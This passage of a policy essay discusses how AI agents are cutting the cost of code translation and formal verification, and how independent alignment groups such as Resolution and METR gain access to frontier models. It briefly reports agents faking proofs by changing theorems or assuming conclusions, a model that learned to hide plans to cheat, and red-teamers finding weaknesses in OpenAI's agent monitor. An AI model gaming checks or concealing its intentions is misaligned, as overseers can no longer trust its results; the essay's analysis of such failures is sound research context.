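| Internal tool at Anthropic, from Python to TypeScript | 165,000 lines of TypeScript | One lead developer, a weekend |
| Part of Ladybird, from C++ to Rust | 25,000 lines of Rust | One developer, about two weeks |
| Proof of the xv6 operating-system kernel | 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code | Two researchers, 102 days |
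| Security proofs for 123 open-source libraries | 180 million lines of proof | 15 named authors |

Anthropic estimates that a million-line translation used to take up to four years and cost $3–4 million in engineering time. The Bun rewrite cost about a twentieth of that in model use, not counting salaries. Anthropic sells the model, so it has an interest in this comparison, but outsiders can confirm that the new code works well enough to ship. Willison found the names of 563 of Bun's Rust files in an ordinary installed copy of Claude Code.

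Planning mistakes also cost less when translation is cheap. Mike Krieger, who led the TypeScript project, ran the whole translation, corrected the instructions, deleted the code and started again, keeping only the third version. A manager who had spent two years and $2 million on a first version would find it much harder to throw away.

The kernel proof is the best comparison with seL4, whose tools and main proof took about 20 person-years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small kernel that MIT uses for teaching. If both worked on it full-time for all 102 days, they spent a little over half a person-year, roughly 1/36 of the labor for seL4. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which used coding agents to build and verify security software, similarly estimates that the cost of such assurance has fallen by a factor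 of 20–40.

The xv6 comparison isn't exact. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are leading experts on operating systems, and they benefited from years of other people's research. Their proof covers the compiled kernel and uses a detailed hardware model with several processors working at once, which seL4's original proof didn't cover. But it doesn't yet show that one program can't learn another's secrets, as seL4's proofs do, or that the system will always eventually respond.

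The largest project may matter most for the Great Refactor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of existing libraries in their compiled form. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Because the method works on existing code, volunteer maintainers don't have to learn Rust or accept a complete rewrite. They still have to fix the bugs it finds, and the proofs cover only the chosen security properties.

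### The human work that remains

People still had to decide what the agents should do. Ladybird's developer chose which parts to translate and in what order, and wrote hundreds of short prompts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the structure of the proof and many of its intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

Good tests matter just as much. Ladybird's developer could compare the old and new versions on a large public test suite and require identical output. Bun also had an extensive suite, but 19 features that had worked before broke in ways the tests missed. *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that people counted 13,365 blocks of Bun's code marked unsafe, where Rust's guarantees are weaker. Anthropic says these blocks contain about 4% of the code and are mostly single lines where Bun interfaces with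 C and C++.

Translating C into fully safe Rust is harder. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) report that earlier methods had succeeded mainly on libraries, and that nobody had shown they worked on large interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Safe Rust often requires data to move through such a program differently, so an agent can't just translate one function at a time. Wang and colleagues developed an agent-based method for these programs.

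Formal proofs reduce the need for testing but make the specification more important. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an encryption component that passed every proof despite a transposition error in its key-derivation code, because nobody had specified the correct order. It also describes an encoder that worked for only one of the settings it was supposed to support. The project relied on known test cases, trials with other people's software and human review to find errors that the prover couldn't.

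Agents can also appear to succeed without proving anything useful. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes agents that leave a gap in the proof, change the theorem, or assume what they were supposed to prove. The researchers accept a proof only after five checks, one of which uses a second AI system, and people examine anything that system flags. The proof checker can be wrong too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean has had a bug in its checker's logic, and advises testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

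A funder also has to decide when an agent should stop trying. *Vero* (2026) tested whether agents could build completely verified programs. Agents that succeeded tended to finish early, while those that failed often spent the rest of their budget on proofs they never completed. Setting one model to work harder roughly tripled the cost and raised the share of specifications it met from 65% to 87%, but the number of fully verified programs rose 13.5-fold. A project that reports 65% of its proofs complete may therefore have very few fully verified programs.

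### What happens to the size of the organization

AI agents have removed much of the reason to hire dozens of engineers to translate code or write proofs, but projects still need people who can choose specifications, investigate strange results and work with maintainers. Suppose a specialist needs two weeks to write and review the specification for one library. Three hundred libraries would need about 13 person-years, or a little over two and a half years for five people. A team of five is much smaller than the 43 people in IFP's plan for the Great Refactor, but the work would still be too much for one developer.

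As AI advances, spending shifts from salaries to computing. ARIA expects its teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week cycle. For a team of three, that is up to £430,000 (about $580,000) per person each year. IFP budgeted $1 million a year for AI services for its 43 staff, or about $23,000 each. The most useful change to IFP's budget would probably be to pay for fewer people to validate translations and spend the savings on computing and maintainers.

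Agents make less difference to the other two example projects. A secure cluster still needs a building, guards and special hardware. Agents can run more experiments for alignment testing, but the experiments need a lot of computing power.

### How quickly each form can start and stop

Small teams also make it easier to change course, but the institution still affects how fast this happens. The table gives the clearest available example of each form. The examples differ in size and period, so they are only a rough guide.

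| Form | Starting | Changing direction | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRO | Nine months from first call to first work in ARIA's canceled plan | Within a quarter, under Convergent's adaptive targets | No published example from Convergent |
| DARPA-style program | Fifteen weeks planned for ARIA's cybersecurity teams | Every eight weeks in the same program | Two conversations, before ARIA made the award |
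| National laboratory or agency | About 18 months for recent contractor-run centers in the US | When the sponsor changes its priorities | About two months for CSIRO's seL4 group |
| Consortium | SEMATECH formed over 1987 and 1988 | SEMATECH gave up its shared factory plan by 1989 | Members can leave one at a time, as three did in 1992 |
| Lab-internal team | Almost at once, using existing staff | As soon as executives agree | OpenAI dissolved Superalignment after ten months |

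DARPA-style programs and lab-internal teams look the most flexible, but ARIA's planned start time is optimistic. More than six months after opening its cybersecurity call, it hadn't named a team. NSF's X-Labs also spend about nine months on planning before their main funding begins, which is long enough for a plan based on the limits of current AI to go out of date before anyone starts work.

ARIA also stopped its £18 million award while that was still relatively easy. A year later, the nonprofit would have had employees, other donors and perhaps a lease, and stopping would have been slower and more painful. CSIRO moved quickly too, but it nearly destroyed a team that other organizations depended on.

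A funder can avoid both problems by making commitments of different lengths. For the Great Refactor, it could promise maintainers five years of support, because their work will continue however good AI becomes. It could buy translation and proofs through one-year contracts and check each year whether a cheaper method exists. ARIA plans something similar in its Scaling Trust program. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a budget of about £10 million over three years for a partner to run a testing arena. The first contract lasts only 12 months, and ARIA can extend it if the partner performs well.

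## Access to frontier models and independence from their makers

Short contracts help a team keep up with AI progress, but they don't give it access to a frontier model. Only a few companies own such models, and supporters of the five forms disagree about whether anyone else can do serious alignment engineering.

People who favor teams inside companies assume that some alignment failures appear only in the newest models or during training, and that companies won't let outsiders study these failures properly. OpenAI's experiment on a model that learned to hide its plans to cheat supports the point about training, because only OpenAI's staff could change the model's rewards. People who favor independence assume that company teams neglect promising approaches, that outsiders can pursue those approaches with the access they have, and that outsiders can publish bad news more freely. All of these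 assumptions could be true, and an outsider might choose a better research question but lack the model needed to answer it.

### Resolution's case for independence

The alignment nonprofit Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* explains that the founders changed the name two weeks later, after discovering that a friend had just started a formal verification company with the same name. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. Daniel Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a small group that studies how neural networks develop during training. Colleagues from the Institute and Timaeus joined them.

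Resolution argues that AI companies mostly react to failures, and that they develop working methods without finding out when those methods will fail. It wants principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also do so on long real-world tasks. Better science of how networks learn could provide some of these reasons.

Mathematical guarantees about training methods could supply others. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue about a question before a judge who may know much less than they do. A guarantee would show that, with enough training and data, debate reduces the chance of unsafe behavior to a tolerable level. Resolution hopes to prove this under simplifying assumptions, then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible. It doesn't expect to prove it for real neural networks.

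The founders want one large organization because they expect these lines of research to depend on each other. For example, debate might be safe once both systems have settled on their best strategies, but ordinary training might never get them there. Specialists in learning theory could help predict where training will end up. Separate groups that shared ideas every six months would have time for only six exchanges if superintelligence arrived in three years.

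A larger organization can also spread the cost of security over more people. If adequate security cost $3 million a year regardless of size, it would cost $300,000 per person for a staff of ten but $50,000 for a staff of 60. Resolution also thought that one large organization could raise money more easily than several small ones. It sought $100–150 million at first, and planned to seek at least ten times more if it could show that AI agents were doing useful alignment research.

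Resolution has a federated structure, to keep the focus of a small team. A handful of research directors report to Irving and choose their own research, staff and team culture. This might work well while there is enough money for everyone. If computing power runs short, Irving will have to choose between divisions, as an executive at an AI company chooses between teams, though Resolution has no product to ship.

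The founders also considered joining an AI company, which would have solved their problems with model access and security and let them see how training was going. They stayed outside partly because they think that if they find only obstacles to alignment, they can say so more loudly from there ("We might need to yell"). They also believe that company safety teams have settled on too few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that urgent work on current models would pull them away from their own work.

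### Resolution's size and progress

Resolution is much larger than a typical focused research organization (FRO). It aims to have 40–80 staff, compared with the usual 10–30, and the $108 million base of its grant is more than twice the budget of Convergent's largest planned FROs. At $350,000 per person-year, the base would pay for 60 people for about five years. The money will probably run out sooner, because Resolution pays well and plans to spend heavily on AI agents.

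The whole grant comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Resolution hopes to add other funders once it has results, and will pass a small part of the money to outside researchers and shared infrastructure. It may make hiring harder for other nonprofits, since it is competing for the same few experienced researchers and doesn't plan to train beginners.

Since the launch, Resolution has opened its first hiring round and added a team for agent foundations, the study of basic concepts such as trust and rational choice that apply to any agent. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* says that most AI safety work, including the team's, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. It also says it is unclear how much AI will speed up the team's research, although Resolution's plan relies on such a speedup. Still, an AI company would be unlikely to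 hire a team with these prospects, so independence does seem to allow different kinds of research.

Another nonprofit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), is taking a different approach. Its founders, who come from cryptography and other fields, want to define safety precisely and then design systems with guarantees that others can analyze. Little of that work needs secret access to a model. But neither organization has yet had time to show that its approach will change how companies train AI.

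### What each kind of access permits

Outsiders reach models in several ways, and each rules out certain experiments.

| Access | What outsiders can do | What they usually can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Question a released model, run it as an agent and sometimes fine-tune it | Look inside it, read hidden reasoning or change its original training |
| Open-weight model | Look inside it, retrain it and publish everything | Learn whether the results hold for the strongest closed models |
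| Research agreement | Use whatever the contract provides, such as private documents or free computing | Go beyond the contract or publish confidential details |
| Early access | Test a model before its release | Run long studies or change how the company trains the model |
| Government testing deal | Test early, with help from experts on weapons or hacking | Force the company to share more or fix what they find |

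Researchers can do useful work through a model's public interface. Betley and colleagues used one to discover that training a model on insecure code could make it malicious in other contexts. A public interface is also enough for much of Resolution's work, because a mathematician who wants a model's help with a proof doesn't need to see its weights. However, Resolution would need deeper access to find out whether debate works in a company's real training.

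Open-weight models, which anyone can download, let outsiders study training directly. A university group could repeat OpenAI's cheating experiment on an open model that writes out its reasoning. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a 2025 talk, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio said that his group used open models and that such models speed up safety research. But he warned that people with the weights can strip out a model's safety training. That gives companies a good reason not to release the weights of their most dangerous models, which safety researchers would most like to study.

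Outsiders can also get access to a model before its release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in its *Updates*. A tester might discover that a new model deceives people, but would have little chance to try several remedies and retrain the model with each.

The gap between insiders and outsiders grows when companies hold back their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos under Project Glasswing. Resolution would then have weaker AI research assistants than the company teams it hopes to complement. It also expects that a company may sometimes be unable to share a model because someone else, presumably a government, has a say in who gets it.

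### The security that hosts demand

A company that shares secrets with an outsider has to trust the outsider's security as well as its own. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

In 2026 attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive in either incident.

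The risk would be far greater if METR held model weights. Suppose a company protects its weights at RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop routine operations by leading state agencies, and gives a copy to a nonprofit that can stop only amateurs. A state agency that wanted the weights would attack the nonprofit. Companies are therefore more likely to let outsiders send questions to a model, or work on company machines, than to give them a copy.

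### Bengio's appeal and the case for staying

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio asked safety-minded employees to leave and give up their inside access. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that company safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a month earlier, on the fatalism of colleagues who expected the race to continue and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

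Bengio offered his own nonprofit, LawZero, as an alternative without shareholders. He said that it and similar groups lacked time and people, so he had an interest in recruiting his readers. But Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, which made the offer more credible.

*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) reports that many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped. If they leave, less conscientious people may replace them, and if they stay, they may contribute to enormous harm. The fear of being replaced is reasonable for someone who can influence how a company trains or releases a model, but less convincing for someone whose advice the company ignores.

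Some work also has to happen inside the companies that make frontier models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to help design Claude's character and the constitution that describes it. Only Anthropic can train Claude on a draft constitution and see what changes, though outsiders can criticize the draft. Resolution agrees that some alignment problems are best tackled by people inside the companies.

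Employees can also speak out to some extent. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) notes that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, which hadn't happened with earlier resignations. But they were giving a general opinion about risk. An employee who wanted to publish confidential evidence that a particular model was unsafe would face much greater obstacles, and would normally still be bound by confidentiality after resigning.

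People disagree about how much such statements achieve. In the online discussion *Safety researchers should take public stance*, one commenter questioned whether pushing for a ban on superintelligence was the best plan, and whether the silence of company safety staff was a major obstacle to a ban. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* takes a stricter position than Bengio, arguing that people who join a leading company to do only safety research badly misunderstand its incentives.

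Bengio's advice suits some employees much better than others. A theorist who needs only a public model would lose little by leaving, and might gain the freedom to work on a problem with no immediate use. An engineer who tests remedies during real training runs could no longer do that work after leaving. If every such engineer left, the companies would probably keep training models with less safety work, at least until a government stopped them.

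### METR inside Anthropic

Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR to try to keep some of the advantages of working both inside and outside an AI company. Benton worried most that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. METR had already begun work inside Anthropic, and in October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's.

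EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team at Anthropic has six people. They have company laptops, desks and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Sizov's October 2026 report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can demand redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

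The first large assessment showed that such access can reveal a lot, though little of it may reach the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

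An outsider with access only to a public interface couldn't have combined this evidence. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but nearly everything worth knowing about the speed of AI research could help a competitor, so this seemingly narrow criterion can justify redacting most of a report.

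METR still disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Two months earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that METR's staff have close social ties to the people they assess, that about 35 employees can't monitor a company with thousands, and that METR accepts free use of Anthropic's models, which is worth a lot of money. Anthropic could also end the arrangement.

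METR's published disagreement weakens the charge that its social ties make it useless, although readers can't know what it might have written without them. Staffing is easier to fix than social ties, because METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough to pay its current staff for almost six years at $350,000 per person per year. It could use some of that money to buy the computing it now gets free. METR also relies on donations and has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest that it can't remove.

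Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is probably the worst of these problems, though Gyges treats it as the least. A bank, by contrast, can't expel its supervisor after an embarrassing finding. An evaluator that might lose access has a reason to save its criticism for serious matters, even if nobody threatens it.

Gyges's point about money also applies to Resolution. The main donors behind Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic, and Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there. This doesn't mean anyone will interfere with Resolution's research, but an organization that wants to be free to criticize every AI company would be better off with a second large funder that has no stake in any of them.

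### Letting outsiders build

Most of METR's work inside companies is assessment, which can reveal that a safeguard is weak. Alignment engineering also requires building a better safeguard and trying it in training. Short secondments, in which a researcher temporarily works at another organization, come closer to this kind of engineering. In 2026, a METR employee and a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehavior. They found several new weaknesses, as a METR employee had at Anthropic in the spring.

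Longer stays could let outsiders build things. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists an Anthropic Residency that pays established technical leaders to do research there for six weeks to six months. A member of Resolution could use such a placement to try debate on a real model, if Anthropic agreed. The visitor would be less independent while Anthropic was paying, so it would be better if the nonprofit kept paying the salary and both sides agreed on publication rights before the visit.

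Secure rooms could give more people access to frontier models. Some government statistics offices already let approved researchers analyze confidential records on controlled computers, and staff check the results before anyone takes them away. An AI company could let researchers study a model's weights in the same way. NIST reports that its AI center has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analyzing data without copying it.

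A secure room would suit interpretability, because researchers could look inside the model there and take away only a few charts. It would suit training experiments less well, because they need many of the company's chips and may reveal its methods. The company would have to review results quickly and publish its reasons for withholding any, or it could suppress unwelcome findings by delaying them. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Outsiders could repeat a test more easily if the company kept an old model available in the room after it stopped selling it.

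Companies can also fund independent bodies, as OpenAI does through the Alignment Project. A pooled fund run by someone else protects researchers from losing their funding if they displease one company, but it doesn't give them access to frontier models. A better arrangement would add a company's promise of access for a fixed period, which the company could end early only for a security breach or similar misconduct.

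Companies can't safely publish some of the evidence. A government institute could read the unredacted version and say whether it supports the outsiders' conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute would be a good candidate, since it already tests advanced models and doesn't compete with the companies that make them.
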